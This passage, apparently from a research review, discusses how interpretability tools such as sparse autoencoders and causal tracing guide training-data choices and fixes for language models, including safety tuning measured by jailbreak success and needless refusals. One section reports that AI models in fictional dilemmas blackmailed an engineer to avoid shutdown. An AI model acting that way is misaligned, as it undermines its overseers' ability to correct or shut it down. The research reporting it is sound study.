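To see whether coverage improves behaviour, the Qwen team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 general instructions plus various sets of safety examples. They tested each version on other requests from WildJailbreak. Safety accuracy in the table is the average of the success rates for resisting harmful requests and for answering harmless ones.

| Safety examples added | Attacks that succeed | Harmless requests refused | Safety accuracy |
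|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 3.5% | 61.75 |
| 8,000 natural | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75 |
| 4,000 natural, 4,000 random synthetic | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00 |
| 4,000 natural, 4,000 feature-driven | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75 |
| 40,000 natural | 16.5% | 43.0% | 70.25 |
| 120,000 natural | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75 |

The feature-driven set, with 8,000 safety examples in total, came within a point of 120,000 natural ones. The random synthetic control shows that synthetic data alone didn't produce the gain. The Qwen team got similar results when a different language model wrote the examples.

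But the whole gain came from refusing fewer harmless requests (20.5%, down from 34.5%). If the natural data lacked whole kinds of harmful request, as diagnosed, filling those gaps should have made attacks less successful, but attack success rose slightly, from 22% to 24%. Perhaps the new examples included both harmful and harmless requests on the same unusual subjects, which would help the model separate them. Training on only the harmful or only the harmless half of the synthetic data would have tested this.

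Every rate in the table is a multiple of half a percentage point, which would fit a test with 200 requests of each kind. If so, attack success rose by only four requests, which could easily be chance, while refusals fell by 28, which probably isn't. The refusal rate also varies widely with natural data alone, from 34.5% to 43.0% to 21.5% as the dataset grows, so it would be useful to know how much it varies between training runs on the same data.

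Whether the feature-driven set is better also depends on how bad a developer considers each error. Compared with random synthesis, attack success was 4 points higher and needless refusals were 15.5 points lower. A developer who considers a point of attack success more than about four times as bad as a point of needless refusal should prefer the random set.

### Does coverage predict performance?

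Before the Qwen team's experiment, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, had tested a similar method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta. They measure coverage against a large reference corpus for the task:

$$\mathrm{FAC}=\frac{|F_{\text{data}}|}{|F_{\text{ref}}|}$$

Here $F_{\text{ref}}$ is the set of task-relevant features that the reference corpus activates, and $F_{\text{data}}$ is the set that the training data activate. For each missing feature, a language model writes a few candidate examples from the feature's description. The researchers pick one that activates the feature strongly and one that activates it weakly, and include both in the model's prompt as a guide for writing the final examples. This method reached higher coverage than prompting with the description alone.

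The method beat seven other ways of generating data on all four tasks tested. On detecting toxic requests, it scored 62.6 out of 100, compared with 58.8 for the next-best method and 49.6 for the full human-labelled dataset. On instruction following, it won 20.3% of comparisons against a much stronger model after a correction for length, compared with 11.3% for the next-best method.

Across training sets for toxicity detection, feature coverage and the final score had a correlation of 0.95. This doesn't establish that coverage raised the scores, since datasets with high coverage may also be better in other ways. Li and colleagues got better evidence from a second experiment, in which they wrote examples for 30%, 60%, 90% or all of the missing features while keeping the total at 200 examples. The score rose at each step. Adding examples without covering more features helped less.

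Other details evidently also matter a lot. When the same Llama model wrote its own training examples in a test of sampling settings, its best toxicity score was 49.1, below six of the seven alternatives in the main comparison. The number of examples per feature may explain much of the difference, because scores rose as it increased from one to five. Early results on mathematics and programming were weaker, and Li and colleagues suspect that features from a single layer cannot capture multi-step reasoning.

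They also exchanged features between model families. Qwen2-7B improved by 1.6 to 5.1 points more when the missing features came from Llama than when they came from Qwen2 itself, depending on which model wrote the examples. Missing features, like the failure captions that carried over from one image classifier to another, seem to reflect gaps in the dataset more than peculiarities of the model.

The Qwen team also used coverage to judge whether a benchmark contains more questions than it needs. One measure of redundancy is how well small random subsets of the questions preserve the ranking of models, but that requires testing every model. The team compared it with a measure based only on how quickly random subsets activate all the features that the full benchmark activates. Across 17 benchmarks, the two measures had a rank correlation of about 0.85. This is probably partly because both tend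 to rise with the number of questions, although one benchmark with 26,529 questions had relatively low redundancy.

### Selecting from examples that already exist

Many developers have more fine-tuning data than they need and want to choose a good subset. Yang, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder*, do this with an SAE that has 131,072 features. Their greedy method sorts the examples from longest instruction to shortest and selects each one that activates at least one feature not yet in the collection. When it reaches the end of the list, it clears the collection of features and goes through the remaining examples again. A second method selects an example if its overlap with the features collected so far is below 80%.

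The table shows how often the resulting models followed every instruction in a prompt, on a test whose instructions a program can check. The base model was Llama-2-13B, and the examples came from the public datasets Alpaca and WizardLM.

| Selection method | Alpaca, 1,000 | Alpaca, 3,000 | Alpaca, 5,000 | WizardLM, 1,000 | WizardLM, 3,000 | WizardLM, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New topic tags | 20.7% | 22.4% | – | 25.5% | 30.9% | 32.7% |
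| Dissimilar embeddings | 21.6% | 23.1% | 27.2% | 25.0% | 28.5% | 30.5% |
| Longest instructions | 18.3% | 30.3% | 27.4% | 23.5% | 28.3% | 31.6% |
| SAE, greedy | 26.8% | 29.8% | 27.0% | 24.8% | 34.8% | 32.0% |
| SAE, overlap | 23.5% | 28.8% | 29.0% | 25.8% | 29.8% | 33.5% |

An SAE method scored highest in five of the six columns. With 3,000 WizardLM examples, the greedy method nearly matched training on all 70,000 (35.5%), but it was best in only two columns. The table also has no row for random selection, which often does well in such comparisons.

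Length is a serious confound. Yang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.92 between the length of a text and the number of features it activates, and use this to explain why choosing the longest responses works well. The correlation also means that a method that seeks new features will favour long texts. On Alpaca, taking the 3,000 longest instructions beat both SAE methods.

The overlap method's published rule divides the number of features an example shares with the collection by the number of features collected so far, and accepts the example if the result is below 80%. Once the collection has more than 1.25 times as many features as any single example, the result is always below 80%, so the rule accepts everything. Because the examples are in order of length, the rule should then select much the same data as taking the longest instructions. Yet the two rows differ by 5.2 points in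 the first column. Either the experiments used a different rule or training runs on similar data can differ by several points.

Another test gives the greedy method better support. In it, a language model compared responses with those of a stronger model. After a correction for length, the model trained on 5,000 greedily chosen examples won 22.8% of comparisons, while the model trained with the closest rival selection method won 9.6%. The greedy method's advantage therefore can't come only from longer answers.

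An SAE can also help find the kinds of data a model handles badly. *BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compares two language models on the same text. For each word, it joins 768 numbers that describe the word's context, taken from a third network, to the probabilities that the two models gave the word. It trains an SAE on the combined vectors, with enough weight on the probabilities that they affect the SAE's features. Some of these features correspond to kinds of text where one model does better. *BEHAVIORBOX* keeps a feature if the typical difference in probability is above 0.1, or if one model's probability is typically more than $e\approx 2.7$ times the other's.

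Tjuatja and Neubig's method found very specific differences between models, such as how well they predict the word "were" in phrases like "if you were". Larger models predicted archaic spelling and dialect better than smaller ones, and models fine-tuned for chat were better at dialogue. The method also found differences between models with almost the same average performance. It shows where a model is weak but not why, because it never reads the activations of the models it compares. If a large and a small model were trained on the same text and only the small one predicts archaic spelling poorly, training it on more old books might help, but so might adding capacity. Tjuatja and Neubig judge the features by inspecting them and do not train a model on the result.

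### A penalty on language features

A developer can also use a feature as part of the training objective. Multilingual models sometimes switch to the wrong language mid-answer, for example by inserting Chinese characters into Thai text. In *SASFT*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) used SAEs to look for the cause, and *Qwen-Scope* includes their results for the Qwen models.

They first identified features that are much more active on one language than on the others. The Chinese feature's activation rose over the few tokens before an unwanted switch to Chinese. To test whether this caused the switch, they subtracted the feature's direction from the model's activations at the preceding token. Switches became less frequent, and subtracting more reduced them further. Subtracting the English feature made little difference.

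Subtracting a feature at every step while the model is in use would be cumbersome, and large changes can damage other abilities. Deng and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the fine-tuning loss:

$$L=L_{\text{CE}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{s\in S}\max\big(0,\;f_s(x)-\alpha_j\big)\Big]$$

Here $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, $S$ is the set of features for the unwanted language, and $f_s(x)$ is a feature's value before the SAE sets negative values to zero. The threshold $\alpha_j$ is the feature's average value in normal text in language $j$. Suppose the Chinese feature averages −2 in Thai text and rises to 1 at some token. The penalty is then 3. With a threshold of zero it would be 1, because the rise from −2 to 0 would be ignored. In most tests, a threshold of zero worked less well, and in one case it made switching more common than ordinary fine-tuning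 did.

The researchers tested all thirty combinations of five models, three unwanted languages and two dataset sizes. They compared the feature penalty with two remedies that don't require looking inside the model: reinforcement learning that rewards staying in the right language, and a penalty on the predicted probabilities of tokens in the wrong language.

| Training | Answers with an unwanted switch, average of 30 cases |
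|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.64% |
| Reinforcement learning with a language reward | 0.56% |
| Penalty on tokens | 0.41% |
| Penalty on SAE features | 0.24% |

The feature penalty more than halved the rate of switching in 23 of 30 cases. It beat the token penalty in all 30 and the language reward in 28. This is unusually good evidence that a feature-level explanation can lead to a better remedy, because a developer who saw the errors would try the token penalty. The token penalty acts only on the final prediction, while the feature penalty can act on several earlier layers, which worked better than acting on one. The weakest results included switches to Chinese in Qwen3-8B, which fell by only 31% and 26%.

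The side effects were mixed but small on average. On seven standard tests of the five models, scores rose in 19 cases, fell in 15 and stayed the same in one. Qwen3-8B lost 2.1 points on a test of general knowledge and 2.9 on a test of common sense, but gained 2.4 on programming. The token penalty lowered the same model's score on the common-sense test by 8 points.

### Why the same penalty would not suit repetition

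Language models occasionally repeat the same passage until they reach their output limit. The Qwen team looked for features that cause this by comparing the first and last occurrences of the same token in a looping answer, so that differences between words could not affect the result. Some features became far more active as the loop continued. Amplifying these features made normal answers repetitive, and suppressing them reduced repetition in answers that would otherwise have looped.

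The Qwen team decided against penalising the repetition features, although this was the obvious remedy by analogy with language switching. The same features were also active when the model repeated text for good reasons, such as restating a question at the user's request or going through the options in a multiple-choice problem, so a penalty could have damaged these useful abilities. The team rejected it without training a model on it. A developer who had seen only the looping answers would have had no reason to expect this problem.

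They turned to reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and training makes the better ones more likely. Ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble with rare faults. If a model loops once in 1,000 answers and writes eight answers to each prompt, fewer than one prompt in 100 produces a loop to learn from. The Qwen team made sure that every prompt produced a bad example. For each group of $G$ answers, the model wrote $G-1$ normally and one with the repetition feature amplified:

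$$h'=h+\alpha d$$

where $h$ is the activation vector, $d$ is the feature's direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. They had first tried to produce better answers by amplifying features, but this did not supply the precise reasoning that correct answers need, and it made the text less fluent. Poor fluency matters much less in an example that the model learns to avoid.

In all three models they tested, with 1.7, 8 and 30 billion parameters, looping fell quickly to a very low level. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced it only modestly. The effects on other abilities, compared with the same models before reinforcement learning, were uneven:

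| Model | Following instructions: ordinary | Following instructions: with bad examples | Multilingual maths: ordinary | Multilingual maths: with bad examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | −2.2 | −1.9 | −0.3 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.6 | −2.1 | +0.8 | +2.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | +0.3 | −0.7 | +1.1 | +5.8 |

The gains in mathematics could come from fewer answers looping before they reach a result. The instruction-following test, where scores fell, includes requests to repeat text. Scoring those requests separately would show whether the new remedy caused some of the same damage that led the Qwen team to reject the penalty.

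It is also unclear whether the bad examples had to come from an SAE. The Qwen team had already collected looping answers to find the features, and could have added some of those to the groups or made loops by copying a sentence many times. Comparing these with the amplified answers would have shown what the features contributed to the remedy. Their contribution to rejecting the penalty is clearer.

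### Sparse autoencoders against simple baselines

SAEs have often looked less useful once researchers compared them with good alternatives. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on SAE features for 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or ungrammatical sentences. They compared these probes with five standard methods, including logistic regression, trained directly on the model's activations.

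Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE probes would help a developer who already had the five baselines. For each task, the developer picks the method that does best on validation data, and only then looks at the test score. Choosing by test score would favour the side with more attempts. With plenty of data, the developer chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Adding SAE probes also did not help on average when training data were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong.

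How well SAE probes appear to perform depends heavily on the choice of baseline. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the probes use every token in a text instead of only the last, the probes beat the standard methods in 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. But the standard methods still used only the last token. After the researchers added a baseline that learns which tokens to use, the SAE probes won in only 8.7% of tasks.

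These results are relevant to a classifier in *Qwen-Scope* that flags a text as toxic if any of a few selected features activates. In English, its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of toxic texts it catches, was above 0.90. It needs few labelled examples, and people can trace each decision to a feature. However, logistic regression on the same activations would probably do at least as well, and *Qwen-Scope* reports no comparison with it.

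Kantamneni and colleagues also used SAEs to look for faults in datasets, which is closer to choosing a remedy. In a set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one SAE feature often activated on ungrammatical sentences that had been labelled grammatical. The majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the dataset's labels. In a set of human and AI-written texts, the researchers used a feature that responded to punctuation to discover that the AI texts tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. A developer could trim these endings before training a detector.

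Logistic regression also led to both discoveries. It flagged many of the same mislabelled sentences, and when the researchers applied it to ordinary text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. The SAE's one remaining advantage was that the single feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences, probably because the wrong labels had influenced the regression during training, whereas the SAE had learned its features without them. SAEs may therefore be more useful for finding label errors than for ordinary classification.

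Another of their examples shows how relying on a feature to measure coverage can mislead. A feature that seemed to represent living rooms identified English sentences that mention them almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. On French translations its score fell to 0.64, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. Measuring coverage with this feature would make a French dataset that often mentions living rooms appear to lack them. The Qwen team's toxicity features had a milder form of this problem. Those found in English worked well in several European languages but much less well in Arabic, Chinese and Amharic.

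### Training on cases like the test

The Qwen team used requests from WildJailbreak both to look for gaps and to measure their results. Better scores on these requests may not carry over to different situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found this problem with another kind of safety failure. In fictional dilemmas, several AI models had taken seriously harmful actions to achieve their goals, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, and the researchers wanted to stop this behaviour in Claude.

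Kutasov and colleagues also diagnosed a gap in the training data, but they did so without an SAE. Almost all of Claude's safety training had consisted of conversations, whereas in the dilemmas the model acted on its own with software tools. They considered whether other parts of training had encouraged the behaviour, but alignment improved during reinforcement learning, which counted against that explanation. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary safety exercises also reduced the failures, even though the exercises never required the tools.

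The direct remedy was to train on dilemmas like those in the test. Training on about 10,000 examples in which the model behaved well only reduced Claude Sonnet 4's failure rate from 22% to 15%. When the researchers used responses that also reasoned about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1%. But the training did not improve results on separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of misbehaviour.

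A dataset of only 3 million tokens did as well on the test and better on an audit. In its examples, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, which is quite unlike the situations in the test. Kutasov and colleagues think the data worked because they teach the reasons for good behaviour. The quality of the responses mattered. When the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles, the failure rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

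The prompts in those two versions were of the same kind, and only the responses differed in quality, so a coverage score calculated from the prompts could not have predicted the difference. The Qwen team's method has the same limitation because it checks feature activations on the prompts to decide which synthetic examples to keep. Their result of 77.75 might reflect a better general ability to recognize harmful requests, or only a better fit to WildJailbreak. Testing the same fine-tuned models on requests from an unrelated source would help determine which.

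## Whether locating a fault tells you how to fix it

Penalising the Chinese feature reduced unwanted switches to Chinese, so in that case the place where the researchers found the fault was also a good place to correct it. But in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that knowing where a language model carried a learned fact barely helped them predict where they could best change it.

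### Tracing a fact and editing it

Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, estimates where a language model carries a fact while it processes a prompt. It takes three runs:

1. The model reads a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", and the researchers save its activations. In this run it gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. The researchers add random noise to the vectors that represent "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
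3. They repeat the noisy run, but restore the saved activations at one point in the network.

The tracing effect at that point is the share of the lost probability that returns:

$$\frac{p_{\text{restored}}-p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{clean}}-p_{\text{noisy}}}$$

If restoring the activations raised the probability of "Seattle" to 0.462, for instance, the effect would be one half.

Hase and colleagues applied this method to GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, using 652 facts that it could complete correctly. They restored only the outputs of feed-forward layers, which Geva and colleagues had described as a kind of memory. They restored about five neighbouring layers at a time and took the largest effect over all the tokens, which gave each fact one score per layer.

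They then edited the facts with ROME, a method that Meng and colleagues had developed alongside causal tracing. ROME makes a small change to one weight matrix so that the model gives a new, false answer. In GPT-J it normally edits layer 6, because tracing effects averaged over many facts are largest in the early layers. But for many individual facts the largest effects were elsewhere, for example in layers 1–3 or 16–20. Hase and colleagues therefore edited every fact at nine different layers, one at a time. They measured success by the rewrite score, the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that the edit achieved:

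$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}-p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}}$$

If edits worked best where the model carried the fact, high tracing effects would go with high rewrite scores. At layer 6 the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. Across all the layers, the tracing effect explained very little of the variation in the scores:

| Information used to predict the rewrite score | Variation explained |
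|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Which layer the researchers edited | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

There was little variation for tracing to predict in this test. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so most of the variation probably came from failures at the last layer. The paraphrase score, which measures whether the new answer also appears when the prompt is reworded, had more variation left for tracing to explain. The choice of layer explained only 27.9% of it, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%.

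Replacing a fact might also be the wrong kind of edit to test, since causal tracing measures how the model recovers the correct answer. Hase and colleagues tried four other kinds, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, each with four editing methods. Tracing helped most when the edit was meant to make the model answer a noisy prompt correctly, which is nearly what tracing itself does, but it still explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in rewrite scores. It explained at most another 0.3% for erasing a fact, where knowing the fact's location might seem most useful.

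The result also held for a second model, a second dataset and another way of locating facts, which sets activations to zero instead of restoring them. It held even for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. But all the facts were simple ones in short English prompts, and larger models might behave differently.

### Overriding a fact and removing it

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. Each layer of a transformer adds information to a running total, so a strong enough edit to one layer may outweigh the original fact wherever the model stores it. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They find this surprising because later layers need the right information from earlier ones. They leave the idea for others to test.

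Causal tracing still helped in designing ROME. It drew attention to the last token of the subject ("le" in "Space Needle", which GPT-J splits into pieces), and ROME works better on average when it targets that token. As with the rule about receptive fields and idle layers, studying many cases led to a good general method, but analyzing each case separately added little.

The rewrite score measures only what the model outputs. If a developer has to remove someone's phone number from a model, overriding it may not be enough, because the number could still be stored in the model. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) therefore compares causal tracing with a search for the layers where the model first looks up a fact. For facts about sports, the search uses probes that predict the correct sport from the activations at each layer. The paper hypothesizes that edits should target the lookup, because an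 attacker might find another way to extract knowledge that remains in later activations.

Any such method is hard to check because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact, and comparing two methods shows only whether they agree. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing where the facts would be stored. They trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, divided into six groups. Training on a group's details could change only that group's randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights, while training on ordinary text could change them all. The researchers then used existing unlearning methods to remove three groups' details and keep the other three.

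The existing methods did well when judged by the models' answers, but they were very imprecise in which weights they changed, and attacks could recover the details. When Boglioni and colleagues restricted a simple gradient-based method to the correct weights, it erased the details thoroughly and resisted the attacks.

This is good evidence that location can matter when the goal is removal, and that current methods are poor at finding it. But the correct weights formed a small, separate set only because the researchers arranged it. An ordinary model may store a phone number across weights that also serve other functions. Even knowing exactly which weights those are might not make it possible to remove the number without damaging the model's other abilities.

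### Three standards for a diagnosis

Hase and colleagues could test causal tracing because it makes a definite claim about each fact. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that interpretability can help people evaluate and repair models only if its claims meet three scientific standards:

- **Falsifiability:** a targeted test or intervention could prove the claim wrong.
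- **Reproducibility:** the method finds the same mechanism in repeated runs, and the interpretation still holds on unfamiliar inputs.
- **Predictiveness:** the claim specifies what the model will do under new conditions, so it can reveal failures before anyone sees them.

Lee and colleagues illustrate the need for the third standard with a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish and has to choose a gender. Suppose that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form could then represent either the profession or the gender, and the training data can't show which. They would decide between the two interpretations by testing unfamiliar cases, for which the interpretations lead to different predictions. The right fix depends on the result, because suppressing the neuron might reduce a bias if it represents the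 profession but would damage correct translations about men if it represents the gender.

Lee and colleagues judged four families of methods against these standards, and none met all three:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

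A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that experts have chosen, then uses only those to reach its answer. Lee and colleagues count these models among the successes of interpretability because Koh and colleagues reported in 2020 that expert corrections significantly improved one that assessed arthritis from knee X-rays. However, these corrections fix individual predictions while the model is in use, and experts have to define the concepts for each task.

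The standards are sensible, but the ratings are rough, because Lee and colleagues give no scoring procedure and rate whole methods, even though one method can produce both good and bad claims. They give SAEs only a "maybe" for falsifiability, yet the claim that a Chinese feature causes unwanted language switches was easy to test by subtracting the feature. Predictiveness seems the most important standard for choosing a remedy, and many readings of a network's internals do not meet it. For example, the internal measures of plasticity correlated with a network's ability to learn in some settings but not in others.

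### SAE features from different training runs

Among the methods that developers use to choose data, the clearest failing is the poor reproducibility of SAEs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the same activations from Pythia-160M, in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to maximize the pairs' average similarity, once using the encoder's directions and once using the decoder's. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

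The two SAEs shared only 42% of their features. With a larger dictionary of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, the overlap was 30%. Training for longer increased the overlap. SAEs that keep only a fixed number of the strongest features overlapped less than SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty.

Many of the unshared features were still interpretable. One SAE had a clear feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The feature paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to short strings of characters inside longer words. A developer who used a single SAE to list the features missing from a dataset would therefore get a list that depended partly on the seed.

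Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. This isn't directly comparable with the 42%, because they used a looser matching rule, a different model and a dictionary half the size. Most features reappeared in nearly all the other runs or in almost none. Deleting unstable features damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than deleting stable ones, even when they deleted four times as many unstable features. As a group, the unstable features also covered similar directions in each run, so different SAEs seem to divide the same region of activation space in different ways.

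A developer looking for gaps in data could ignore many of the unstable features, because they more often described fragments of words, which would be poor guides to what new examples to collect. But unstable features were also active less than half as often as stable ones, so keeping only the stable features might discard some of the rare concepts that a dataset is most likely to lack.

Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the features are reproducible either. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on small amounts of data from several models and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. On Google's Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction was usually very close to the full-data result by 25 million tokens, but most features still had no close match by the same 0.7 rule:

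| Training tokens | BatchTopK: limits how many features are active | ReLU: penalises feature activity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

In one example, the best match for a feature about cancer and other medical topics was a feature about mathematical expressions and computer code. A developer would collect very different examples for each feature. Ghosh and colleagues recommend explicitly checking that individual features are reproducible before relying on them.

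Their figures may even overstate how much SAEs agree. In two of the three example pairs, the matched features have the same index number in both SAEs. This would be extremely unlikely by chance and suggests that both SAEs started from the same random weights. SAEs that also had different seeds would probably agree less.

The text used to train an SAE matters too. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, studied a direction in a small Qwen chat model that separates harmful requests from harmless ones just before the model refuses or answers. They trained one SAE on web text and another on conversations, with the same settings and number of tokens. The web SAE needed more than 32 features to match the direction better than a single feature from the conversation SAE. Its most relevant feature was often active at the end of the model's answers and had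 no obvious connection to refusal. Lee and colleagues cite this result but reverse it, describing a refusal feature found in chat data that failed on web text.

Kissane and colleagues think harmful instructions were too rare in web text for the SAE to learn a feature for them. If so, a developer using the web SAE to look for gaps in safety data could miss refusal altogether. The researchers trained only one SAE on each dataset, so part of the difference could be due to chance.

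Unstable features can still lead to useful data. Li and colleagues improved Qwen2 with features from Llama, so the features did not have to be the only correct description of the model. Repeating such an experiment with SAEs trained from several seeds would show how much the improvement depends on the particular set of features.

### Choosing a network by its explanations

An explanation can also help a developer choose among existing networks. Jia, Frank and colleagues tried this in *Studying and Exploiting the Relationship Between Model Accuracy and Explanation Quality*. Their networks had to recognise kahikatea, a conifer native to New Zealand, in photographs. Experts had marked the trees in these photographs. The researchers defined explanation quality as the probability that a pixel inside the marked area has a higher attribution than one outside it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

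More accurate networks tended to have better explanations, with correlations of 0.67 to 0.79 across seven networks, depending on the attribution method. Jia and colleagues therefore saved each network after every one of 50 epochs and chose the version with the highest score on

$$\alpha\times\text{accuracy}+(1-\alpha)\times\text{explanation quality}$$

They calculated this score on a small validation set and repeated the experiment with ten random splits of the data. These are the average test accuracies across the seven networks:

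| How the researchers chose the version | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 82.6% |
| Explanation quality alone | 80.7% |
| 80% accuracy, 20% explanation quality | 82.9% |

With the best weighting for each network, the gain over accuracy alone was between 0.25 and 0.88 points for six networks and zero for the seventh. A developer would not know the best weighting in advance.

The validation set had only about 53 photographs, which may explain part of the gain. Accuracy could change only in steps of almost 2 points, so many versions of a network must have tied. Explanation quality could break those ties, but so could the validation loss, which also varies smoothly and needs no expert markings. Jia and colleagues don't compare the two.

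Another result suggests that chance played a large part. For one network, AlexNet, choosing by explanation quality alone gave 82.3% test accuracy when only about five of the validation photographs had expert markings, but 79.9% when all of them did. More markings should not make the choice worse. The study is weak evidence for using explanations to guide selection, although the method requires little expert work if a few markings are enough.

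### What a reading is worth

The studies so far measure very different things, from rewrite scores to matched features, so it is hard to say how useful a reading is. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman argues in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* that researchers should first define the decision by specifying the possible states of the world, the available actions, the information the decision-maker receives, and a rule that scores each action in each state. She thinks calls for concrete and validated interpretability research, like the one from Orgad and colleagues, leave too much of this undefined.

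Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, give the mathematics. Let $u(a,s)$ be the score for action $a$ in state $s$, and let $v$ be a signal, such as a reading. For a decision-maker who knows how signals and states go together, the signal is worth

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}_v\Big[\max_a\,\mathbb{E}[u(a,s)\mid v]\Big]-\max_a\,\mathbb{E}[u(a,s)]$$

The first term is the expected score when the decision-maker can choose a different action for each signal. The second is the best expected score without the signal.

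Suppose a network performs poorly because it has either too little capacity or too little data, and the two causes are equally likely. The right remedy would raise accuracy by 4 points and the wrong one would do nothing. Without further information, either choice has an expected gain of $0.5\times4=2.0$ points. A feature-level explanation that identifies the cause correctly 70% of the time raises the expected gain to $0.7\times4=2.8$ points, which is 0.8 points more.

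Now suppose the developer already has a learning curve that is right 80% of the time, and that its errors are independent of the reading's errors. The curve alone gives an expected gain of 3.2 points. Adding the reading leads to two situations:

| The curve and the reading | How often | Chance that the curve is right |
|---|---|---|
| Indicate the same cause | 62% | 90% |
| Indicate different causes | 38% | 63% |

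The curve is the better guide even when the reading conflicts with it, so the developer should always follow the curve. Agreement between the two makes the developer more confident, but the reading never changes the choice, so the expected gain stays at 3.2 points.

A reading with the same average accuracy can be useful if the developer knows when to trust it. Suppose it comes with a confidence score. The score is high in 40% of cases, where the reading is right 95% of the time, and low in the rest, where it is right only about 53% of the time, so its average accuracy is still 70%. The developer can follow the reading when the score is high and the curve otherwise. The expected gain is then $4\times(0.4\times0.95+0.6\times0.8)=3.44$ points, so the reading adds 0.24.

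A developer with enough time and compute to try both remedies can also get the full 4 points without a diagnosis. A reading can then only save time. Trying the remedies in random order takes 1.5 attempts on average, compared with 1.3 when starting with the remedy chosen from the reading and 1.2 when starting with the one chosen from the curve. Readings are therefore most useful when each attempt takes a lot of time or compute, such as when a remedy requires training a large model from scratch.

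To apply this calculation to real networks, we would need to know how often a reading identifies the right remedy across many different faults. The Qwen team's feature-driven examples did better than an equal number of random synthetic ones, but a single success doesn't show how often the approach works.

Hullman also warns against testing explanations on tasks where even perfect information would barely help. Rewriting facts with ROME is such a task, because always editing layer 6 already achieved 99%, and a perfect guide to the best layer for each fact could have added only 1 point. The paraphrase scores are therefore better evidence against causal tracing than the rewrite scores.

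Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation calculated entirely from a model's inputs and predictions cannot contain more information than those inputs and predictions. An ideal decision-maker who already had them would therefore gain nothing from the explanation. The same reasoning applies to a developer with unlimited time, who could use the network's weights and data to work out anything an SAE reveals. For real developers, an explanation is useful if it makes that information easier to find and use.

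Guo and colleagues measured this difference in a simulated audit. The auditor had to decide whether a model's training data had included toxic comments, based on text and a list of the most important SAE features. Three features contained nearly all the information needed. But when a language model acted as the auditor, three features raised its accuracy by only 2 points and five raised it by 4, so it failed to use most of the useful information in the explanation.

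## Whether people choose better fixes when they see explanations

People often fail to use the information in an explanation, like the language model in Guo and colleagues' simulated audit. Several research teams have planted faults in models and given people explanations to see whether they notice the faults. Most of these studies end once a participant has judged the model or named the fault, before anyone chooses a fix.

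### Four planted faults

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted four kinds of fault in image classifiers and compared fifteen attribution methods. They scored the attribution maps by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

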